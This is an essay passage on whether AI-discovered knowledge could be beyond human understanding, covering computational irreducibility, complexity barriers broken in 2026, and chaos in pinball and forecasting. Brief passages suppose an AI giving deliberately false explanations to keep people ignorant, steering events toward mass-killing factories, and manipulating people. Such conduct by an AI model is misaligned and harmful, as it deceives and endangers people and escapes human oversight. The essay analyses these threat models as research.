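The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry defend a more modest claim, that we cannot infer the limits of human knowledge from the limits of the human brain. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) accepts that our brains can form only some of the possible representations of the world. But two minds can represent the same thing differently. One creature might locate a point on a map by its coordinates, while another might divide the map into squares, pick the one containing the point, divide that into smaller squares, and so on. Both could find the point as precisely as they liked, even if neither could think the way the other does.

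Vlerick also objects to judging people by what they can do without help. McGinn, who argued for cognitive closure, once gave flying as an example of something people should not even attempt. Vlerick points out that people fly in aeroplanes. Scientists also have help, from instruments, mathematical notation, colleagues, and the work of earlier scientists.

McGinn could reply that tools only add power, while closure is a lack of the right concepts. Vlerick answers that tools also change people's concepts. For example, Immanuel Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other. Einstein used mathematics that other people had developed to produce a theory in which they are neither.

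Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens report that humans will never understand curved space because they evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity. Human brains have changed little since then, yet physicists now understand curved space well. This weakens the comparison between humans and rats. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may resemble adding machines, while people resemble computers, which developed from adding machines but can do vastly more. The Conversation's *Human intelligence* cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that a dog cannot understand the question of whether there is a largest prime number, whereas people can ask the questions that are supposedly mysteries to them.

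But help from others does not always bring understanding. Vlerick gives the example of a colour-blind man who learns which objects are red by asking his wife. He can then sort those objects correctly, but he never sees what they have in common and needs her help to sort a new one. People who rely on an AI's answers may end up in the same position.

Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares a problem closed must show that no possible combination of tools would help, including tools not yet invented. That is a fair demand of McGinn, who claimed to know that people will never explain consciousness, but it is too much to ask of someone who thinks only that some problems are probably closed. Nobody knows what future tools will do, so the optimists can't promise that one will work either. Vlerick admits that parts of the world may be beyond our understanding.

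### A theory that nobody can picture

Quantum mechanics is the best example of a counterintuitive theory. Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on it, said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". Yet its predictions are extremely accurate.

One experiment uses two half-silvered mirrors. The first gives each particle of light, or photon, two possible routes. The second brings the routes back together and sends the photon to detector A or detector B. If the experimenter blocks one route, half the photons hit the block, a quarter reach A and a quarter reach B. If the experimenter then opens that route, and the two routes are exactly matched, every photon goes to A and none reach B, though one would expect half to reach each detector.

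Physicists explain this by giving each route an amplitude, a number that can be negative, unlike a probability. They add the amplitudes and then square the total to get the probability. In this experiment each amplitude has a size of ½, and the two have the same sign at A but opposite signs at B:

- A: (½ + ½)² = 1
- B: (½ − ½)² = 0
- Either detector, with one route blocked: (½)² = ¼

A student who learns the rule can apply it to an experiment with three routes, even though nobody can picture what the photon is doing. Beginners have to trust the mathematics, according to Boudry and colleagues, but experts can often predict roughly what a calculation will give, and sense that a result is wrong before they can say why.

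Some of this intuition comes from more familiar things, such as sound. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. A similar limit applies to all waves, which is why a very short sound has no clear pitch. If Δx is the spread of a wave's position and Δk is the spread of its wave number (how tightly packed its ripples are), then Δx Δk ≥ ½. In quantum mechanics, a particle's momentum is p = ħk, where ħ is a constant of nature. Multiplying both sides by ħ therefore gives Heisenberg's principle, Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2.

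Physicists understand quantum mechanics in the sense that they can explain its results and use it in new cases. They understand less well why its rules hold. Deutsch thinks the theory describes many universes, and many physicists disagree. Still, quantum mechanics shows that people can understand a theory that seems absurd.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* goes further and argues that scientific access to something does not depend on grasping it intuitively. This is a good reply to McGinn, but it gives more reason for optimism about science than about human understanding, which is the concern with xenocomplexity. If an AI produced a correct theory that nobody could explain or extend, science would have gained a theory that people still did not understand. Boudry and colleagues accept that this could happen.

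### Teaching someone from 1600

People developed quantum mechanics themselves, over decades, but an AI might present them with a finished technology far beyond their own science. They might still be able to catch up. An educated person from 1600 could probably learn how a nuclear weapon works from a few years of good lessons, although a day's visit to a weapons factory would be useless.

The central idea is short. Matter is made of atoms, which the student may already have read about in the Roman poet Lucretius. When a tiny particle called a neutron hits a uranium atom of the right kind, the atom splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If two of these neutrons each split another atom, and this keeps happening, then one atom splits, then two, then four. After 80 doublings, the total is 2⁸¹ − 1, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.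 Each doubling takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second. A real bomb blows itself apart before all its uranium has split, but the student would now know why it explodes.

Students can learn four centuries of physics in a few years because their teachers leave out the failed attempts. So if an AI made 400 years of progress in a month, people might still be able to learn what it had found.

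However, people invented the technology in this example, so we already know they can understand it. An AI's treatment for ageing might consist of a thousand changes to a patient's cells that work only in combination, with no principle connecting them. It would then resemble the long wins in chess endgame tables, and there might be nothing to teach. We can't assume that the AI could explain its treatment as we explain a bomb, because that is the conclusion in dispute.

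The AI must also be able to teach. A system can be excellent at finding answers but poor at working out what a learner is missing, although researchers have taught grandmasters some concepts from a chess program. The AI must be willing to teach too, because a system whose goal was to keep people ignorant could give them a simple, satisfying and false explanation. Generations of astronomers understood Ptolemy's false theory that the Sun goes round the Earth, so feeling that you understand an explanation doesn't show that it is true. A better test is whether people can use the explanation to make correct predictions without asking the AI.

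### When more time is not enough

Deutsch treats memory and speed as caveats. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that differences in quantity can be so large that we should treat them as differences in kind. For example, he compares writing down a thousand-digit number with counting up to it. Both are possible given unlimited time, but writing the number takes about 17 minutes at one digit per second, while counting to it takes around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds at one number per second. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

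How much a faster computer helps depends on how quickly the work grows. Suppose a person does one step per second for 40 years without sleeping, and a computer does a billion billion steps per second for just as long.

| Steps needed for a problem with n parts | Largest problem the person can finish | Largest problem the computer can finish |
|---|---|---|
| n² | about 35,000 parts | about 35 trillion parts |
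| 2ⁿ | 30 parts | 90 parts |

Deutsch is aware of this. He told Patel that many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. But if there is no shortcut, an alien or an AI could not solve them in that time either, so they are not xenocomplex.

The harder cases for Deutsch are tasks that a machine can do and a person cannot. A calculation of 10¹⁵ steps would take this computer a thousandth of a second and the person about 32 million years. The person can use the computer to get the answer, but understanding has to happen in the person's own mind. Deutsch considers an alien whose explanation takes up a terabyte, and says that we could enlarge our brains to hold it. A terabyte of plain text is about 170 billion words, or more than 500 lifetimes of reading. No implant can yet put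 that much knowledge into a brain, so nobody alive today could understand the explanation unless someone found a much shorter version.

Five hundred people might be able to share the reading if they could summarise their parts for one another. Boudry and colleagues point out that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, but that the scientific community does. The community can do this because its specialists exchange summaries. An engineer, for example, can tell a theorist how accurate a detector is in a few numbers. If every page of the alien's explanation depended on every other page, the readers couldn't summarise their parts in this way.

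What people can understand also depends on which tools they are allowed to use. Aaronson asks whether a test of human ability can fairly allow pencil and paper if it forbids a computer. For understanding, a reasonable rule is to allow any tool as long as the person can explain and apply the result afterwards. Under this rule, Einstein could work with a pencil, but someone who only copied an answer from a screen would not count as understanding it.

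Aaronson has another example that favours Deutsch. The task is to put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. There are 10³⁰⁰³ ways to assign pigeons to holes, and the search programs Aaronson describes take an exponential number of steps trying possibilities. A person sees at once that the task is impossible because there are more pigeons than holes. A good explanation can therefore save more work than any increase in speed, and people may find one for a problem that now looks hopelessly large.

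Minds need explanations because their memory and time are limited. With unlimited memory, someone who knew no Mandarin could hold a conversation in it by looking up each reply in a table of every possible conversation. Aaronson notes that such a table would be finite, but much too big to fit in the observable universe. A real speaker can converse with an ordinary brain because they know the grammar and what the words mean. An explanation that a person could follow only with unlimited memory lacks much of what makes explanations useful.

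### What each side must concede

Deutsch has to concede that "people can understand it" sometimes means only that the laws of physics don't forbid people from understanding it. That doesn't help a doctor who has to decide this week whether to trust a treatment designed by an AI. Deutsch also needs a way to tell whether something has an explanation without relying on whether people understand it. Otherwise, whenever people fail to understand something, he can say it has no explanation, and his claim becomes trivial again.

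Those who believe in xenocomplexity can't rely on the limits of an unaided brain or the strangeness of a theory as evidence, because neither shows that people can't understand something. They also need to say whether the obstacle is the length of the explanation or a concept that people cannot form. If it is length, someone might find a shorter explanation. If it is a missing concept, they need to say why people would not acquire it through teaching and new notation, as people did with curved space.

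Both sides could accept that any limit may be gradual. Boudry and colleagues compare it to getting bogged down in a swamp rather than running into a wall. Each advance takes more effort than the one before, and fewer people can follow it, until perhaps nobody can. But people making such slow progress would find it hard to tell whether the next step was impossible or would just take a very long time.

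## The case that some problems defeat every mind

A problem that no mind can solve is not xenocomplex, since xenocomplexity requires that another kind of mind could succeed. Some limits that seem specific to humans may apply to every reasoner, including AI. Computer scientists have proved that such limits exist, but have proved much less about whether they affect the problems people care about.

### Processes with no shortcut

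Wolfram, a physicist who has studied simple programs since the early 1980s, bases the argument on systems whose rules are fully known. One is Rule 30, a cellular automaton: a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together at every step. A cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
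| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 30. Starting from a single 1 with 0s on either side, the first five steps are:

```
row 0         1
row 1        111
row 2       11001
row 3      1101111
row 4     110010001
row 5    11011110111
```

The middle cell of row 2 has 111 above it, so it becomes 0. The cell to its right has 110 above it and also becomes 0, and the next has 100 above it and becomes 1. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and continues to look like a series of coin tosses. One way to find its millionth entry is to run the rule, which means filling in up to a trillion cells.

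A process is computationally irreducible if no method reaches its outcome with much less work than running it. The word "much" is needed because small savings are always possible. For example, anyone can skip every other row of Rule 30 by working out in advance which cell each of the 32 possible five-cell blocks produces after two steps.

Part of the pattern is easy to predict. From row 2 onwards, every row starts with 110, and the fourth cell is 0 in even rows and 1 in odd rows. It alternates because the new fourth cell depends on the old second, third and fourth cells, which are either 100 or 101, and the rule turns 100 into 1 and 101 into 0. So we can tell that the fourth cell of row 1,000,000 is 0 without running the rule. Wolfram calls a regularity like this a pocket of computational reducibility. He argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them, and that science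 mostly consists of finding them.

Wolfram argues that the answer to whether AI could solve all of science is "inevitably and firmly no". He bases this on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that natural processes, brains and AI systems can all perform computations only up to the same level of sophistication, so none of them can systematically get ahead of the others. This principle is a conjecture. Even for Rule 30, it was unsettled in 2019 whether finding the nth entry in the middle column takes at least about n steps, and Wolfram offered a prize that year for an answer.

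In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a narrower theorem. It implies, for instance, that some problems can be solved by a program in n³ steps but not by any program in n² steps, where n is the length of the input. One such problem is to take the text of a program, run the program on that text for a set number of steps, and give the opposite answer. Any program that always finished in fewer steps would give the wrong answer for its own text. The theorem covers every program, so greater intelligence doesn't help. But the problem is artificial, and nobody has shown that a living cell or an economy contains anything like it.

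### What AI can still find

Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts in a cellular automaton. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and he trained it on 32 million examples. He gave it the top half of each pattern, and it had to continue the pattern. It did well where the behaviour was simple, but where the behaviour was complicated, it was often roughly right but wrong in the details, and small errors grew into larger ones.

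This is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because Wolfram also reports a network failing at a much easier task. He gave it part of a smooth wave, like the motion of a weight on a spring, and asked it to continue the curve. It reproduced the part it had seen but got the rest wrong, and larger networks helped only somewhat. A one-line formula describes that wave, so the network failed even though a shortcut existed. A modern AI system would probably write a program to run the cellular automaton and get every cell right, but the program would take as long as any other way of running the rule.

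Wolfram expects AI to be more useful for finding pockets of reducibility. He gives the example of a cloud of points that looks random until someone turns it to an angle that reveals a regular pattern. A machine can try far more angles than a person.

Larger minds could also use more of these pockets at once. Wolfram notes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that each human language has around 30,000 common words, while a neural network may form millions of internal concepts, most of which have no human name. A bigger brain might therefore model the world more precisely than ours, although it could not overcome irreducibility. So Wolfram's view allows for xenocomplexity. If a pocket is too large for a human mind but not for a bigger one, the bigger mind would see a pattern in what people see only as noise.

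### Hard in the worst case

Computer scientists have a more developed theory of difficulty. A problem belongs to the class NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, given a suitable certificate. "Quickly" means the checking or solving time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP.

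Most experts believe that no quick method exists for any NP-hard problem, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still described it as unsolved on 28 November 2026. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in the conjecture at 96% that month.

AI has already proved a related limit. The permanent of a square table of numbers is much like the better-known determinant. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, both are sums of 20! products, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand steps. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released proofs on 23 November that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and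 multiplications it requires must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of rows, however they are arranged, and this is as true for an alien as for us.

NP-hardness concerns worst cases and exact answers, so it often matters less than it seems. In the travelling salesman problem, 20 cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips, and checking a billion a second would take nearly two years. A method from 1962, which builds up the best routes through larger and larger groups of cities, needs about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. At the same rate, it would finish 20 cities in under a second, but 50 cities would take about 90 years. Yet researchers have found a route through one set of 85,900 points and proved that it is the shortest, which was possible because that set was far from the worst case.

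A good route is also much easier to find than the best one. A computer can quickly find the shortest road network that connects all the cities. If that network is 100 km long, the best round trip must be at least 100 km, because removing one leg leaves roads that still connect every city. Driving each road in the network once in each direction visits every city and takes 200 km. Skipping cities already visited doesn't lengthen the trip, as long as the direct way between two cities is never longer than a detour. The resulting route is therefore at most twice as long as the best one. For cities on a flat map, other methods can get within 1% of the best route, or any other chosen margin, in time that grows as a fixed power of the number of cities.

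For other problems, even a nearly optimal solution may be hard to guarantee. Suppose a museum wants to post guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. A simple method is to choose any unguarded corridor, post guards at both ends, and repeat until none is left. The chosen corridors share no junctions, so even the best plan needs a separate guard for each, and this method uses at most twice the minimum number. Researchers had already shown that guaranteeing anything noticeably better than twice the minimum is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) lists the conjecture among the results that an OpenAI model proved in October 2026. But this too is a limit on guarantees for all possible museums, and the manager of a real one may easily find a plan that uses very few extra guards.

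Many practical problems that seem too hard for people may therefore be far from any universal limit. Finding the lowest-energy fold of a protein is NP-hard even in very simplified models, but AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. Evolution keeps proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are probably not the worst cases.

### Truths with no short reason

With unlimited time, a mind could solve any travelling salesman problem by trying every route. Gregory Chaitin showed that a reasoner cannot reach some truths even with unlimited time. These truths concern description length, the size of the shortest program that prints a given string.

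Suppose a mathematician's axioms, together with a program that lists everything that follows from them, take up 10,000 binary digits. Adding perhaps a few hundred digits would make the program search for a proof that some particular string has a description length of more than a million digits, and then print that string. If the search succeeded, a program of under 11,000 digits would have printed a string that was proved to need more than a million. So if the axioms prove only true statements, the search never succeeds.

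Yet almost every record of two million coin tosses has a description length of more than a million. The mathematician can be nearly certain of this for a particular record, but cannot prove it. A superintelligence with a billion digits of axioms could prove it for some strings, but could not prove that any string has a description length more than a little above a billion.

Chaitin's number omega packs many such truths into one number. It is the probability that a program chosen by tossing a coin for each digit eventually stops:

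Ω = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p that stops.

For this to work, no program may be the beginning of another. If the only programs were 0, 10 and 11, and 10 ran for ever while the others stopped, omega would be ½ + ¼ = ¾.

Anyone who knew the first 1,000 binary digits of omega could find out which programs of up to 1,000 digits ever stop. They would run all programs side by side, adding up the probabilities of those that had stopped, until the total reached the known digits. Any program of up to 1,000 digits still running then would never stop, because its probability would push the total too high. No general method can settle which programs stop, so no program can print all the digits of omega. Chaitin proved that a set of axioms can determine only about as many digits of omega as the axioms contain, plus a fixed number. Adding a missing digit as a new axiom assumes the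 answer without giving a reason for it.

These limits are certain, and they apply to every mind that reasons by fixed rules. It is much harder to show that they affect any question people ask for reasons other than studying the limits themselves. In 2003, Chaitin discussed whether mathematicians should adopt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a new axiom. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of a more general version. The hypothesis had gone unproved for more than 160 years even though a proof was possible.

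### Two barriers that fell in 2026

Computer scientists had also come to treat some ordinary calculations as needing a fixed minimum number of steps. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. To test −8 in the sorted list −8, −3, 1, 2, 5, 7, a program looks for two other numbers that add up to 8. It starts with the two ends of the rest of the list, −3 and 7. Their sum is too small, so it moves up from −3 to 1. Then 1 + 7 = 8, and the answer is yes. Each starting number takes one pass through the list, so n numbers take about n² steps.

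The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network. A standard method considers each of the n points in turn as a possible stop between every other pair, which takes about n³ steps. In decades of work, researchers had sped up this method and the n² method for 3SUM by only small factors. They adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower the exponents 3 and 2, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too. In February 2026, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul et al.) still called 3SUM's exponent a "long-standing barrier".

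Eight months later, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both hypotheses, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude had discovered. Known methods convert both problems into finding selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Claude adapted a multiplication method from 1982 to skip work needed only for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other formulas, without success.

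Earlier proofs had established the barrier, but only for restricted kinds of program. For example, a program that examines the numbers only by testing combinations of three at a time needs about n² tests to solve 3SUM. The new algorithm works differently, so the proofs do not apply to it.

The saving is tiny. The new exponents divide the number of steps by n^0.0008 for 3SUM and by n^0.0005 for shortest paths. For a million numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.011, so the new method would save 1.1% of the time if each algorithm took exactly as many steps as its formula suggests. At a billion steps per second:

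| Task | Time with the old exponent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 1 million numbers | 16 min 40 s | 11 seconds |
| 3SUM, 1 billion numbers | 31.7 years | 190 days |
| Shortest paths, 10,000 points | 16 min 40 s | 5 seconds |
| Shortest paths, 1 million points | 31.7 years | 80 days |

Halving the time for 3SUM would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even the table overstates the savings, because the formulas leave out constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as "enormous". If those factors made each step of the new method only a thousand times slower, it would not become faster than the old method until the list reached 10³⁷⁵⁰ numbers.

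Later proofs soon made the result easier to understand. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, used AI agents to help shorten the central part of the first proof from about 18 pages to 7, though with weaker exponents. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, then gave a solution for 3SUM of about five pages, based on a technique that others had used for a different purpose in 2010. Their method also speeds up the search for five numbers, or any larger odd number of them, that add up to zero, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to do. So the old barrier had stood partly because nobody had combined ideas that were already known.

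A bigger hypothesis, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted the same month. It concerns the 3-SAT problem, in which one has to choose "true" or "false" for each of n variables to meet a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that every method needs time that grows exponentially in n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refute this, because their exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. A weaker hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, has not been refuted. If it is true, most of the old conclusions about other problems still hold, with slightly smaller exponents.

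Nothing changes in practice here either. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would become faster than older ones only when the number of variables itself has about 2.6 billion digits. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP that there would be no immediate consequences for almost all people (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

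Many computer scientists expected the exponent for multiplying two square tables of numbers to eventually come down to 2. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 2.25 for methods built from ordinary arithmetic. A method with that exponent is faster than any earlier one for large enough tables, but no mind will ever find a lower exponent for methods of this kind.

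### A limit on people or on every mind

A proof that a problem defeats every mind must cover every possible method and address the question people want answered. The old theorems about 3SUM did not cover every method. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but that rules out a quick method only if P ≠ NP. Even then, its hardness is little guide to whether a delivery firm with 50 particular addresses can quickly find a route within 2% of the shortest, which may be all it needs.

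Where there is no proof, researchers can compare a clever method with step-by-step calculation, giving both the same amount of computing. If the middle column of Rule 30 is irreducible, a superintelligent AI limited to a trillion operations should get hardly any further down it than a simple program with the same limit. If the AI reliably got much further, people must have missed a shortcut. That shortcut would be xenocomplex only if people still could not grasp it after a serious attempt to learn it from the AI. If the AI did no better than the program, that would be weak evidence of a universal limit, since a later system might succeed.

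Researchers could test the long chess wins in a similar way. If a program played a 500-move win perfectly, and was far smaller than the endgame tables and far faster than the search that builds them, it would show that the moves have a structure grandmasters have not seen.

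## Whether chaos lies in the phenomenon or in the observer

Rule 30 is hard to predict because it takes so much calculation, even for someone who knows every cell of the starting row. The calculation for a chaotic system may be trivial, but the system is still hard to predict because any small error in the starting state soon grows until the forecast is useless.

SeeReason suggests that the label "xenocomplex" reflects human limits. For chaos, this could mean three things. The first is that the extreme sensitivity of chaotic systems is an illusion, which is false. The second is that behaviour looks disordered only because nobody has found its rule, which is true of some systems but not others. The third is that our present instruments and models determine how soon forecasts fail, which is partly true.

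### How a small error grows

Suppose we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole-number part each time. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Starting from 0.301, it gives 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816 and 0.632. The gap doubles at every step, growing from 0.001 to 0.032 after five steps, and after ten steps we can no longer use the second sequence to predict the first.

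In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that has crossed the point. So a person who knows only the first ten binary digits of the starting number loses one at each step and has none left after ten. A superintelligence that knew the same ten digits would also run out after ten steps, even though the rule is easy to understand and apply.

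Mathematicians describe this growth with the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two starting states differ by a tiny amount δ₀, then after a time t they typically differ by

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

More exactly, λ is the long-run value of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) for a vanishingly small δ₀. A system is chaotic if λ is positive and its motion stays within bounds. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. In the doubling example λ is ln 2, or 0.69 per step, so the Lyapunov time is 1.44 steps.

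A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest error the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ gives the forecasting horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The system determines λ, the instruments determine δ₀, and the user chooses Δ. Sensitivity is therefore a property of the phenomenon, while the prediction horizon also depends on the observer. The observer's influence is weak, though, because δ₀ affects the horizon only through a logarithm. AI Impacts describes this as logarithmic returns on better measurement. In the doubling example, making the starting number a thousand times more precise extends the horizon by only about ten steps.

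Lyapunov times vary enormously. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives a Lyapunov time of typically under a second for networks of neurons and probably more than 100,000 years for the flow of the Earth's mantle. The mantle may well be chaotic, but that would not prevent people from forecasting its flow over the next century.

Predicting a chaotic system for ever would require knowing its state to infinitely many digits, which no instrument supplies. This is a reply to the objection that chaos must lie in our ignorance, because an observer with perfect knowledge, like the one Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, could predict any deterministic system for ever. Among the most precise measurements ever made is that of the electron's magnetism, which physicists know to about 13 decimal digits. That precision would let someone follow the doubling rule for 43 steps.

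### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball table. A ball moves without friction among three disks, each with radius R = 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between them.

Imagine two parallel paths towards the same disk, a tiny distance db apart. Because the disk is curved, the paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. If a path would miss the centre by b = R sin θ, then db = R cos θ dθ, so the difference in angle, dθ, is at least db/R. The bounce doubles that difference, and the two paths leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. By the time the ball has travelled 5 cm to another disk, the gap between the paths is at least

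2L dθ ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) has grown by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might hit the next disk in the middle or miss it altogether. With λ = ln 5 per bounce, the horizon formula gives:

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
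|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | about 3 |
| 0.001 mm | about 6 |
| The width of an atom | about 12 |
| A thousandth of the width of an atom | about 16 |

A thousandfold improvement in measurement thus lets us predict only about four more bounces. Heninger argues that nobody can predict more than 12, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This is wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball. The principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be fixed, and momentum is mass times velocity, so a heavy ball's velocity need only be slightly uncertain. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the best compromise between precision in position and in velocity leaves an uncertainty of about 10⁻¹⁷ m in the ball's position when it reaches the next disk, which is small enough to predict about 22 bounces. Gravitational-wave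 detectors already measure heavy mirrors moving by less than that distance.

The conclusion still holds with the corrected number. Predicting those ten extra bounces requires ten million times the precision, and on a real table, air molecules and the vibrating surfaces of the disks would spoil the forecast much sooner. Treating the ball as a quantum object doesn't help either. Heninger explains that its wave spreads at the same rate as the ordinary error, until there is some chance of finding the ball almost anywhere on the table.

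### Playing well without predicting

Heninger also concludes that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan to do consistently well. AI Impacts uses three games to illustrate how far human ability can be surpassed. Almost everyone can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, computers have shown that chess can be played much better than people play it, and no intelligence can plan more than a few bounces ahead in pinball.

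But some people are extremely good at pinball, as Heninger acknowledges. Heninger explains that professionals keep the ball away from the disks by catching it on a flipper and sending it up ramps that return it to them. In the online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reviewer quotes Gwern Branwen's observation that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, stopping only when they are too tired to continue. The difficulty of predicting the ball's path among the disks therefore does little to limit how well people can play.

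Critics also replied that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, then people shouldn't be able to plan either, yet they farm and sail in unpredictable weather. A superintelligence would do little better than us only if people had already found nearly all the regularities in the world, which chaos theory doesn't show.

A player can also correct the ball as it moves. Suppose a camera locates it to within 0.1 mm after every bounce and a fast device nudges it back towards the intended path. The error grows to about 0.5 mm by the next disk, and the device reduces it to 0.1 mm again. The device could keep the ball on course for thousands of bounces, though a forecast from one of the camera's measurements would hold for only about three. It needs only log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce.

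Some controllers need no information. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates fast enough. About 23 vibrations a second are enough for a 10 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm up and 1 cm down. Participants in the pinball discussion also mention fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold a turbulent plasma in place without forecasting it far ahead. They conclude that speed, foresight and force can partly replace one another.

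These replies succeed against the claim about skill, but steering requires continued contact with the system. AI Impacts describes a scenario in which an AI's remark slightly changes one person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless if the AI has to work out the whole chain in advance. It is no obstacle to an AI that keeps watching and intervening, although people who were also watching could intervene against the AI.

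The same distinction applies to manipulating people. AI Impacts argues that wherever a brain is chaotic, even a perfect copy would diverge from the original within about a second, so a superintelligence could not test its arguments on an exact simulation of its victim. That seems right, but manipulating someone doesn't require knowing when each neuron will fire. People's habits and wishes are predictable enough, and AI Impacts accepts that rules of thumb and statistics would still work.

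### Randomness that depends on the observer

Chaos limits an observer who lacks measurements. Other processes look random to an observer who has all the data but lacks the rule or the computing power to apply it.

Start with 7, multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Repeating this gives

7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4,

and then the sequence starts again. It looks haphazard, but each number follows from the one before. Programs that produce random-looking numbers from a short starting value are called pseudorandom generators. This one is poor, since its numbers alternate between odd and even, and flaws like that help people to recognise a generator from its output.

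Cryptographers want generators without such flaws. They call a generator secure if no efficient program can tell its output from coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes that they do. The output of a secure generator would have a short description, as the digits of pi do, but anyone without the starting value could do little better than guess the next digit.

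Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this into a measure of how much structure a particular observer can find. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

(length of P) + (average of log₂ 1/P(data)).

The second term measures how unexpected the data are under the program's predictions. An outcome that the program gave a probability of 1/8 adds three binary digits when it occurs. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the structure that an observer with that much time can use. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to the same observer.

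Suppose a secure generator expands a random starting value of 256 binary digits into a million digits. An observer with unlimited time could try every starting value, so for that observer the data contain only 256 digits of uncertainty. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer limited to efficient programs, almost the whole million digits count as random and the epiplexity is close to zero. In this case the disorder depends on the observer. But if the generator is secure, the data would look random to every observer we could build, including a superintelligence.

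Their experiments show how the line between order and chaos can move. They trained language models on rows of 64 cells, each paired with the row that a cellular automaton produces from it 48 steps later. The models soon learned Rule 15, which makes simple repeating patterns. They kept improving on Rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, but made no progress on Rule 30.

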